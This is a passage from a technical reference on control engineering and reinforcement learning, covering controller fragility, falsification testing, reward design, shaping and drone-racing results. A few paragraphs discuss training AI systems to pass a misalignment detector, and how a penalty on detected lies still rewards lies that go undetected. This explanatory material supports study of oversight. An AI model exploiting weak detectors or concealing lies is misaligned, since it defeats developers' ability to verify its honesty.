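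The following year, the journal published an exchange about the examples, *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Makila objected that the problem was already well known and that the examples were badly chosen. He also argued that a designer could fix the fragility by changing the optimisation criterion or by implementing the controller differently. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points.

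Moreira and Basilio's calculations mostly support Makila. They report that the controller in the example above came from an inaccurate calculation, although the corrected version still tolerates changes of only 0.14% in its coefficients. They also show that Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure of fragility can be far too pessimistic, because it compares the size of a change with the size of the whole list of coefficients. In a controller for magnetic suspension, the coefficients range from about 1,500 to almost 10¹⁸, so even an 80% change in a small one is tiny by this measure. The measure implied that this controller would tolerate changes of about 10⁻¹³%, but it actually tolerates changes of 6.58%.

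For the unstable plant, Moreira and Basilio replaced the upper gain margin with a criterion that protects against changes in gain and phase in both directions. The resulting controller is simpler. It stays stable for gains between 0.75 and 1.50 times the intended value, has a phase margin of 19 degrees, and tolerates a 14.2% change in its coefficients. He, Rao and colleagues, in *Fragility and robustness of the control system*, likewise blame design criteria that leave out the stability margin.

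The objection about the criterion is right, and it supports most of Keel and Bhattacharyya's argument. A large upper gain margin is a sensible goal, but the optimiser achieved it by worsening the lower gain margin and the phase margin. The criterion left these out, so an engineer would have discovered the problem only by checking them. This check is routine, and Keel and Bhattacharyya themselves observe that fragility usually appears as extremely poor gain and phase margins. The check also shows that even the better controller has a phase margin far below 45 degrees. Since Moreira and Basilio had already optimised the combined margin, an engineer who needs a larger one should look for a way to change the plant.

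### Using an optimiser to look for failures

Engineers can also test a design by requirement falsification, in which an optimiser searches for inputs that make the simulated system break a written requirement. The engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually" that can be limited to a time interval. For each run, the program computes a number called the robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The optimiser looks for the input that gives the lowest robustness.

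Research groups compare their tools for this in a yearly competition, whose latest results appear in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). One of the test problems is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The tool controls the throttle and the brake, and the requirement is that the speed v always stays below 120 during the first 20 seconds. Its robustness is the smallest value of 120 − v over that period. Suppose two runs give these speeds:

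| Time (s) | Run A: speed | Run A: 120 − v | Run B: speed | Run B: 120 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 5 | 55 | 65 | 68 | 52 |
| 10 | 84 | 36 | 97 | 23 |
| 15 | 101 | 19 | 113 | 7 |
| 20 | 112 | 8 | 122 | −2 |

If the speed only rises between these times, run A has a robustness of 8 and passes, while run B has a robustness of −2 and fails. A tester who recorded only "pass" for run A would not know whether it had nearly failed. The optimiser can use the robustness values to see that run A came closer to failing than a run with a robustness of 30, so inputs like run A's are worth exploring.

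The robustness of a more complicated requirement is calculated from its parts. For "always", the program takes the smallest value over the period, and for "eventually", it takes the largest. For "if P then Q", it takes the larger of the robustness of Q and the robustness of P with its sign reversed. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,200 and the speed at 38. The engine condition has a robustness of −200, which becomes 200 when its sign is reversed, and the speed limit has a robustness of −3. The run passes with a robustness of 200 because the speed limit applies only if the engine stays below 3,000.

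That 200 is a poor guide for the search, however. Small changes in speed don't affect it, because engine speed is measured in much larger numbers. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, avoids the problem by working on one part of the requirement at a time. Somebody has to design the score that guides the search, but a bad design usually wastes only the tester's time, since anyone can rerun a reported input and check whether the requirement fails.

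In the competition, each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. For the speed limit of 120, with inputs that could jump only every five seconds, the results included these:

| Tool | How it chooses inputs | Attempts that found a failure | Average simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | At random | 0 of 10 | |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Fits a statistical model of the robustness | 5 of 10 | 1,132 |
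| ForeSee | Searches part by part through the requirement | 8 of 10 | 473 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro | Asks a language model for suggestions | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The random baseline ran 15,000 simulations without a failure. By the rule for clean runs, an engineer could conclude that random inputs break the requirement less than 0.02% of the time. This is probably true, but drivers do not press pedals at random. To exceed 120 in 20 seconds, the car presumably needs nearly full throttle and almost no brake throughout. An impatient driver would soon drive this way, even though a random test would hardly ever produce those inputs.

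CRLFal treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. Its program chooses an input, observes part of the run, and receives a reward based on how much the latest behaviour contributed to breaking the requirement. GLLMPro gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, the names and limits of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier attempts. A language model can easily guess that full throttle makes a car go fast, but GLLMPro did worse than random inputs on a less obvious requirement, that the gearbox must stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after changing into it. It needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 48 for random inputs. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, partly because some tools couldn't handle every problem and some needed separate tuning for each.

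They also rerun the inputs the tools report, where their checking software supports the problem. FalCAuN, another of the tools, reported some failures that did not reappear. One reason is that FalCAuN checks signals only at intervals, so it can miss a moment between samples when the requirement was met.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the controller may be sound or the failures may be hard to find. For example, no tool broke the requirement that a steam condenser controlled by a neural network should keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. One version of Ψ-TaLiRo tries to settle such cases by estimating how much of the input space leads to failure. For the condenser with constrained inputs, the estimate's upper limit is 0.0027%, at 95% confidence. These estimates need care, because the upper limit for a requirement about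 second gear is zero, even though the same tool broke that requirement in all ten attempts and random inputs broke it after 74 simulations on average.

When a search finds a violation, the engineer knows that the design and the requirement conflict but still has to decide which to change. For example, a car that reaches 120 in under 20 seconds may be what the customer wanted, even though it fails the written test.

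## How reinforcement learning automates the designer's trial and error

An optimiser can search for a good controller as well as for inputs that make one fail. When the trolley overshot its mark, the engineer lowered the weight on error and ran it again. A reinforcement learning program repeats this kind of cycle thousands of times, comparing trials only by their scores.

### Finding a gain by trial runs

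Take the trolley without its camera delay, so that dx/dt = u, and let the control law be u = −kx. The trolley starts one metre from the mark, and the cost gives equal weight to squared error and squared speed. Since the distance shrinks as e^(−kt), the cost of a run is

∫ (x² + u²) dt = (1 + k²) ∫ e^(−2kt) dt = (1 + k²)/(2k)

The cost is 1.25 at k = 0.5, 1.00 at k = 1 and 1.25 at k = 2. The Riccati equation gives the best gain, 1, directly. A program can also find this gain without using that equation or a model of how the trolley moves.

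1. Run the trolley twice, with the gain slightly below its current value and slightly above it.
2. Add up the cost of each run.
3. Move the gain towards the cheaper run, by an amount proportional to the difference in cost.
4. Go back to step 1.

Suppose the trial gains are 0.1 either side of the current one, and the gain moves by 1.5 times the difference in cost:

| Round | Gain | Cost with 0.1 less | Cost with 0.1 more | Change in gain |
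|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.4500 | 1.1333 | +0.475 |
| 2 | 0.975 | 1.0089 | 1.0026 | +0.009 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 1.0075 | 1.0033 | +0.006 |

After six runs the gain is 0.991. It eventually settles at 1.005, because the trial gains on either side, 0.905 and 1.105, have the same cost. This differs from the optimal gain, but it raises the cost by only about a thousandth of a per cent.

Now suppose the engineer cares only about speed and drops the penalty on effort. The cost is then 1/(2k), which halves every time the gain k doubles, so there is no best gain and the search raises k without limit. Within 70 rounds, k passes 3.14. Above that value, the half-second delay in the real trolley makes its swings grow, but in the simulator the cost keeps falling.

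If the simulator included the delay, the same search for speed alone would settle at a gain of about 1.5, with a phase margin of about 48 degrees, which an engineer could accept. The penalty on effort would also have prevented the problem by holding the gain at 1, although nobody added it to guard against a delay.

### Learning from random actions

A neural network may have thousands of adjustable weights, and moving each one up and down in turn would take far too many runs. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by making the actions slightly random and working out from the results how to change all the weights at once. Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula in a common form, here with the control engineer's x and u for state and action:

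∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | xₜ) Gₜ ]

- θ is the list of weights, and J(θ) is the expected return, so J is now something to make large.
- ∇J(θ) is the list of slopes, one per weight, that show how the expected return changes with each weight.
- E is an average over runs, which the program estimates from the runs it has made, and Σₜ adds up the steps in a run.
- π(uₜ | xₜ) is the probability with which the policy chooses action uₜ in state xₜ. The slope of its logarithm gives the change in weights that would make that action more likely.
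- Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. Rewards from before step t don't count, since the action can't have affected them.

The program then adds a small multiple of ∇J(θ) to the weights and makes more runs with the new policy.

Let the trolley's command be −kx plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope of the log-probability with respect to k is then −x(u + kx)/0.1². At the start, with k at 0.5, the rule gives a command of −0.5. The slope is 10 if the noise makes the command −0.6, and −10 if the noise makes it −0.4. Suppose the trolley holds that first command for half a second and then follows the rule without noise. The returns are −1.16 after the stronger command and −1.29 after the weaker one. Multiplying each return by its slope gives −11.6 and 12.9. Their average is positive, so the program raises k.

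The formula doesn't contain the plant's equations, so the program can estimate the slopes from sampled runs without a model of the plant. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) calls this the key insight behind policy gradients. The designer's wishes enter the formula only through Gₜ. The formula doesn't use the slope of the reward, so the designer can include sudden penalties, such as ten points for a crash, that would cause many optimisers to fail.

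### Tuning controllers that already exist

Engineers can use the same methods to adjust a conventional controller instead of replacing it. Most factories run on PID controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, each multiplied by a gain. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021) put the share of PID controllers in industrial process control above 80% in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*.

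*Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) automates the choice of the three gains with a method similar to the trolley search. The program records a step response, shifts the rule that sets the gains in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and scores each new response by its average distance from a target response that the engineer has specified. It combines the results from several directions into a single adjustment. In one simulation, the process had a delay of about a second and its gain grew by 30% over 400 rounds. The program kept adjusting the controller, and the error stayed steady. Rewarding closeness to a target response is safer than rewarding speed alone, because a response that oscillates or arrives too early scores badly.

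On a real plant, some of the trial gains may make the control loop unstable. Lakhani and colleagues therefore start with a cautious controller known to be stable and record its total error over a run. A supervising program monitors the accumulated error in each later trial and switches back to the cautious controller as soon as that error exceeds the recorded total. In their simulations, this kept the loop stable throughout the search.

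Bøhn and colleagues let the program adjust a regulator's weights, Q and R. It also learns how far ahead a model predictive controller should predict and when it should compute a new plan. On a simulated pendulum that has to be held upright, this improved control by 18.4% over the best fixed version and cut computing time by 36%. The method has no mechanism to ensure stability. Bøhn and colleagues argue that an unstable learned controller would suggest that the learning problem was badly posed, which leaves whoever wrote the reward responsible.

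The definition of the reward measurably affects how the resulting controller performs. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained programs to tune PID and predictive controllers under four rewards, then simulated cyberattacks on the controllers. The first reward penalised error linearly, and the second penalised large errors exponentially more. The third rewarded each reduction in squared error. The fourth, named after the stability theorist Lyapunov, rewarded reductions in a sum of squared error and squared accumulated error. The Lyapunov reward gave the best resilience with low error. Training was faster with the linear penalty and the squared-error reward, but the resulting controllers were less resilient.

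Returns under four different rewards are not comparable, so Garcés and colleagues needed other measures to rank the results. They used nine, covering accuracy, amount of computation and recovery from attack.

### Racing drones

Song and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with two optimal control methods that had strong records. The task was to fly a drone through a series of gates in the shortest possible time, which leaves little room for error. The first method, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses model predictive control with a quadratic cost to stay close to it. The second, contouring control, follows a path without a fixed timetable and balances progress along the path against staying close to it.

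The learning program had no path to follow. Its reward at each step k was

rₖ = ‖gₖ − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖gₖ − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. The difference between the distances is the progress made towards the gate. A collision cost 10 points and finishing earned 10. Progress adds up to nearly the same total on a slow lap as on a fast one, so the pressure to hurry has to come mostly from discounting or from a limit on the length of a run.

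All three designs relied on the same simple model of the drone, which the table calls nominal. Song and colleagues tested them from 50 random starting positions in that model and in a more realistic one, both with a delay of 40 milliseconds, and then on a real drone:

| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
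| Realistic model | No lap completed | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No lap completed | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method on the model it was designed for, but on the real drone it crashed straight after launch. The fastest possible flight uses all the available power all the time, which leaves none for corrections. In earlier work, engineers had made the method reliable by limiting thrust to less than the drone could deliver, which slowed its lap time to 6.12 seconds. A version of contouring control that an expert had tuned for reliability at the track averaged 5.8 seconds.

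Song and colleagues then tested why reinforcement learning had won. They trained a policy on the same quadratic tracking cost that the predictive controller used. It did worse on that cost than the controller in both simulators, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They then used one learning algorithm to train policies on two objectives. The policy trained to track the planned flight failed in the realistic simulator, while the one trained on progress through the gates passed every gate and kept closer to the centres. They conclude that learning won because "it optimizes a better objective".

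The experiment supports this explanation well for drone racing. It is weaker evidence about optimal control in general, because both control methods first plan a path and then follow it. In the main comparison, the learning program could also train with randomly varied thrust and drag, although the test of the two objectives left this out. Song and colleagues describe all three formulas, including the better objective, as proxies for minimum lap time. They judged the designs by lap times and crashes, which none of the formulas measures directly.

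Drone racing offers a strong case for automation. A policy for a faster drone trained in ten minutes on an ordinary workstation and needed no adjustment at the track. It completed all 15 laps of one test and later outraced three professional pilots, with the help of cameras in the arena that measured its position almost exactly.

The drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) did without those cameras and located itself with one onboard camera and motion sensors. In April 2025 it won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and three world-champion pilots, with a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps. A network with three layers of 64 units sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The reward had weights for progress, gates, offset, rotation, changes in the motor commands and crashes, and a penalty for not looking at the gates. The team needed that penalty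 because it trained the flying network separately from the vision system and assumed the network would have perfect information about the drone's position.

The team still relied on trial and error. During the competition they tried different reward weights, training settings and amounts of random variation in the simulated drone, which produced six networks ranging from fast and risky to slow and dependable. The most dependable one completed 88.4% of its 43 flights. A human chose among the six. Attempts to automate this outer loop of tuning and selection come later in this reference.

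Simulated lap times for these networks closely matched the real ones. Simulated crash rates were less accurate, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the vision system's errors. The system also could not detect other drones. When four drones raced at once, it hit another team's drone while lapping it and came third.

Training in simulation has also produced physical skills other than flying. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) reports that a robot called Ace beat professional table tennis players using policies trained this way.

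### What a high score is worth after training

The engineers who raced these drones could not have picked the best design from the training score. A general argument with two premises supports this.

1. A test tells engineers something about a design because they did not select the design on that test.
2. Reinforcement learning selects policies on their score.

It follows that a high score after training is weaker evidence of a good design than the same score on an untouched test.

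Random measurement error alone gives the first premise some support. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and each measured score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 points too high, and measuring that policy again will remove the excess.

Simulators add a similar error. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, study training on n simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction and so on. If Ĵₙ(θ) is a policy's average return on those n simulators and J(θ) is its average over all the simulators that could have been drawn, then

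E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where each maximum is over all policies. The left-hand side is the simulation optimisation bias, the amount by which the best simulated score exceeds the best that any policy can really achieve on average.

For example, suppose a floor is equally likely to be smooth or rough. One controller scores 10 on smooth floors and 0 on rough ones, and another does the opposite, so each averages 5. An optimiser with one simulated floor picks the controller that suits that floor and reports a score of 10. With two random floors the reported score averages 7.5, and with four it averages about 6.9. More simulators therefore narrow the gap between the reported score and the true average, and Muratore and colleagues use an estimate of the remaining gap to decide when to stop training. But adding simulated floors cannot reveal the effect of a camera delay that all the simulators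 lack. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, cites a hypothesis from 2010 that the solutions that do best in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator reproduces badly.

The first premise is too strong as stated. The search for k selected a gain purely on its score, yet the score of 1.00 was exactly right, because the runs had no noise and the cost was what the engineer wanted to minimise. The simulated lap times in Abu Dhabi also remained accurate after training. Selection makes a score weaker evidence only when the score differs from what it is meant to measure and the search can reach designs that score better because of that difference. A later section gives the formal results on when this happens.

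An engineer who repeats an acceptance test after every redesign is also using it to select the design, which makes the test a less independent check. Statisticians have the same problem with data they set aside to check their conclusions. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that hypotheses chosen using some data are no longer independent of that data when it is used to test them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes one remedy, in which the analyst queries the reserved data through an algorithm that answers questions without allowing the analyst to overfit to it.

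The second premise is true by construction, but it doesn't show how much the selection matters. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an example. Suppose 10% of the available ideas for training an AI produce a system that does what its developers want, and a test passes 90% of the good systems and fails 90% of the bad ones. Of 100 systems, 9 good and 9 bad ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developers instead train every system to pass, and a bad system needs only a slight change to do so, nearly all of them pass and the chance falls back to about 10%. According to the post, people can also overfit to a test they hold back from training, but this is a much smaller problem in practice.

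A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test may also change how many good systems there are. By Bayes' rule,

odds of good, given a pass = (chance that a good system passes / chance that a bad one passes) × odds of good before the test

If the test is kept out of training, the odds that a system that passes is good are 9 × 1/9, or even. Training on the test may reduce the 9 to 1, but if it also raised the share of good systems from 10% to 60%, the odds would improve to 1.5. This happens in the greenhouse example. Once the engineer penalises fast warming heavily enough, the seedlings survive, although passing the one-degree test adds little information beyond the score. It follows that designers need some other evidence for the requirements they put in the reward, but not that they should keep every requirement out of it.

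Control engineering's own automatic methods do the same thing. Solving the Riccati equation selects the best of infinitely many gains, which is a more thorough selection than any training run achieves. Doyle's controllers minimised their cost exactly and had almost no margin, and trajectory tracking, a product of optimal control, suffered most from the difference between the nominal model and the real drone. The argument therefore applies to any optimised score. A regulator that measures every state has guaranteed margins, which a neural network trained on return lacks. Beyond that guarantee, both fields depend on tests that the optimiser did not use. An engineer who adds the phase margin to an automatic tuner's score will probably get a better margin, but will then need to check something else, such as how the loop behaves when the motor reaches its limit.

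## Where a written reward departs from what the designer wants

An engineer who keeps adding requirements, such as a minimum phase margin, to a score assumes that some complete score exists. Richard Sutton proposed a general form of this assumption, known in reinforcement learning as the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If he is right, every goal has a correct reward and the designer only has to find it.

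### What a reward can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what a program observed and did. Since most environments involve chance, the preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. The reward must be Markov, which here means it depends only on the latest observation and action.

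They prove that a Markov reward, with suitable discounting, matches the preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
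4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility u, which is a number for each whole history whose average ranks the gambles. The fifth condition lets the designer split that number into rewards for single steps. In symbols, it requires that

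u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

If B is an empty history with utility 0, this becomes u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of step t alone. Sutton and Barto's return satisfies the same relation, but with a constant discount rate.

Some sensible goals break these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants to carry as many passengers as possible while keeping the chance of a crash at or below 1% a day. Plan A carries 100 passengers with a 1% chance of a crash, and plan B carries 120 with a 2% chance. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxis go out. Plan A then carries 50 passengers on average with a 0.5% chance of a crash, and plan B carries 60 with a 1% chance. Both plans are now within the limit, so the company prefers B, and this change in preference violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give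 a similar example and report an earlier finding that, in general, a designer can't turn such limits into penalties within a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies the use of several rewards at once, which makes more goals expressible but breaks at least one of the conditions.

Other goals can't be expressed as a reward because the state contains too little information. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. The state is just the robot's square, and the robot can start anywhere. If "always north" is a best policy, north must be a best action in every square, and the same goes for east. But then a robot that goes north in some squares and east in others also takes a best action every time, so it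 scores just as highly. No Markov reward can therefore make every single-direction policy best without also making policies that mix directions best.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general rule that a set of policies can be exactly the best ones under some Markov reward only if it contains every policy that chooses from a fixed list of good actions in each state. No such reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, since always playing rock would score the same.

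The robot's designer can solve this by adding the last move to the state and subtracting a point for every turn. A larger state also helps with some goals that involve risk, such as keeping the return from varying much between runs, because the best action for these goals depends on the rewards already received. These problems therefore come more from what the designer chose to record than from rewards in general. The taxi company's limit is harder to handle because it applies to an average over many possible days.

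In a small environment whose workings are fully known, a program can determine whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, in which each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state. Requiring the acceptable policies to tie for the highest return therefore gives linear equations and inequalities. Abel and colleagues solve these by linear programming, which either produces a reward or shows that none exists. They tested random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no suitable reward existed for some of the sets.

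The method requires the designer to list the acceptable policies first, and a designer who could do that would have little need for reinforcement learning. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a correct reward in each of several environments even when no single reward is correct in all of them. A designer who has tested a reward in one building may therefore need a different one for another building.

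### Missing terms, wrong weights and misleading signals

Even when a correct reward exists, the designer may write a different one. The designer may leave out a term, give the terms the wrong relative weights, measure something other than the intended target, add shaping that changes the goal, or discount later rewards too steeply.

The greenhouse reward left out rapid warming. Similarly, a driving reward that covers progress and collisions but not comfort gives a smooth drive the same score as an equally fast one full of hard braking. If braking late saves even a second, the optimised policy will brake late every time.

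A reward can include the right terms but give them the wrong weights. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a crash. A car that crashes every 200 kilometres earns a net 200 − 100 = 100 points between crashes, while a parked car earns nothing, so the reward favours the dangerous car. More generally, a car that crashes every d kilometres earns 1 − 100/d points per kilometre, so driving scores better than parking whenever d is above 100. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much risk is acceptable. A designer who would keep the car parked unless it could drive a million kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of a million points.

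Knox and colleagues use the continuity condition to make the same check on any driving reward. They look for the probability p of a successful trip at which going out and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the return and the crash happens halfway. For a trip of 10 kilometres, a success is worth 10 points and a crash 5 − 100 = −95, so p is 95/105, or about 0.905. Under this reward the car should go out even if it crashes on nearly one trip in ten.

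During training, a program that still drives badly may correctly learn from a large penalty that it is not fit to drive, and then never move again. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to choose the true value separately from any adjustments that help the program learn.

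Choosing a weight doesn't help if the term measures the wrong thing. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with a negative reward for getting caught lying. Although only the first sounds like a good idea, the two are the same in practice, because the program loses points only for lies that somebody or something detects.

Suppose a lie earns 1 point by pleasing a customer, a detector catches 20% of lies, and each detected lie incurs a 3-point penalty. The average penalty per lie is 0.6 points, so lying increases the reward. Raising the penalty to 10 points brings the average to 2, and these lies no longer increase the reward. But a better-hidden lie that the detector catches only 5% of the time has an average penalty of 0.5 points, so it still does. With the higher penalty, a lie increases the reward on average only if the detector catches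 it less than 10% of the time. A perfect detector would remove the problem, so the fault is in the measurement, and no choice of penalty will fully correct it.

### Shaping that changes the goal, and shaping that doesn't

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, which an untrained agent may never reach, so designers add rewards for progress along the way, a technique called shaping. Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a door, moves 1 metre per step, and earns 10 points for reaching the door, which ends the run. The designer adds 1 point for every step towards the door. The robot can now step forwards and backwards forever, collecting a point on every forward step.

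In a method published in 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell avoided this by basing the extra reward on a potential, a number Φ(s) that says how promising each state s is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the formula for the new reward r′ in terms of the original r:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action that takes the system from s to s′. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. To see the effect on a whole run, add up the discounted extras:

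[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the same happens to every later term except the last. In an endless run, the last term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. In a run that ends, the designer can remove it by giving the final state a potential of 0. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best.

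For the robot, let the potential be minus the distance to the door in metres, and let γ be 0.99. The discounted totals are:

| Behaviour | Reward for the door | Extra from 1 point per forward step | Extra from the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the door | 9.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Steps forwards and backwards for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 3.0 |

Pacing is worth 50.3 points with the simple bonus but 3 with the potential, while leaving is worth 12.8 with either. The potential still guides the robot from the start, because its first step forwards earns 1.02 points and a step back from there loses 0.97. The racing drone's progress term has this form between one gate and the next, with γ set to 1, so the drone had almost nothing to gain by flying back and forth.

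Muslimani and colleagues prove that in tasks that never end, this kind of shaping preserves the order of all policies, including the bad ones, provided they share a distribution of starting states. But it preserves the original reward's order, so if that reward penalises a crash too lightly, the shaped one does too.

### Discounting an outcome away

Even a correct list of outcomes with correct weights can go wrong if the important outcome comes late. Suppose the greenhouse computer acts every ten minutes, loses half a point for each unit of heat, and gains 1,000 points for a healthy crop after 30 days. The harvest is 4,320 steps away. With a γ of 0.99, its value on the first day is 1,000 × 0.99⁴³²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶ points, so the best policy is to leave the heating off and let the crop die. For the harvest to keep half its value, γ would have to be about 0.99984.

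The designer could shorten the delay by rewarding each day's growth, but this is shaping and carries the risks just described. Bowling and colleagues' theorem also allows the discount to depend on what happens at each step. They cite an argument that no fixed γ can represent every preference a reasonable person might have.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Several of these errors can be seen before training. In a review of self-driving research, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers from leading journals and conferences and studied ten of them closely, usually by corresponding with the developers. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last three is a warning sign.

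| Check | What to ask | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee like the potential's? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Does the reward rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
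| Tolerance of risk | How often can the car crash before parking scores better? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Does a trained car's bad habit raise its return? | One clear case |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | All 10 |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count given |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until training went well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
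| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out the reward, γ, the length of a step or when a run ends? | 9 of 10 |

The terms that Knox and colleagues classed as shaping included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for steering straight, and a penalty for changing lanes. Each reflects how good drivers usually behave, but can also discourage good driving. The penalty for changing lanes, for instance, counts against a car that moves over to avoid an erratic driver. The one clear loophole came from such a term. The developers of a simulated racing car reported that it did not take the best line round the track because their reward kept it in the middle.

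Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres a car must drive between crashes before driving scores higher than not driving under each of the nine rewards. Even under the most cautious reward, driving would score higher in a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans do.

None of these cars was about to drive on a public road, and one of the nine tasks was a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards. They also chose the ten papers arbitrarily, and deciding what counts as shaping or as a missing outcome takes judgement. The comparison with a parked car takes much less judgement, because almost everyone would rank the two drives the same way. The returns in that comparison are undiscounted, although nearly all the teams discounted rewards during training.

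Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in reward design when the designer is adjusting a shaping term kept separate from the true reward, or when watching a trained car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. Otherwise, they warn, the designer may end up with a reward that works only with the algorithm and length of training used to test it.

### How experts and beginners write rewards

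*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this warning in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

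Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students at American universities, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Each had an hour and thought aloud while working. Giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise was an obvious correct answer, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

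The reward had to work in all 12 possible arrangements of the food and water. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the experts' final rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were as far apart as possible. The other 53% of the experts had therefore submitted a reward that failed to describe the task.

The recordings suggest why. In 83% of the sessions, the participant judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and that having both problems was worst, and chose these values:

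| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
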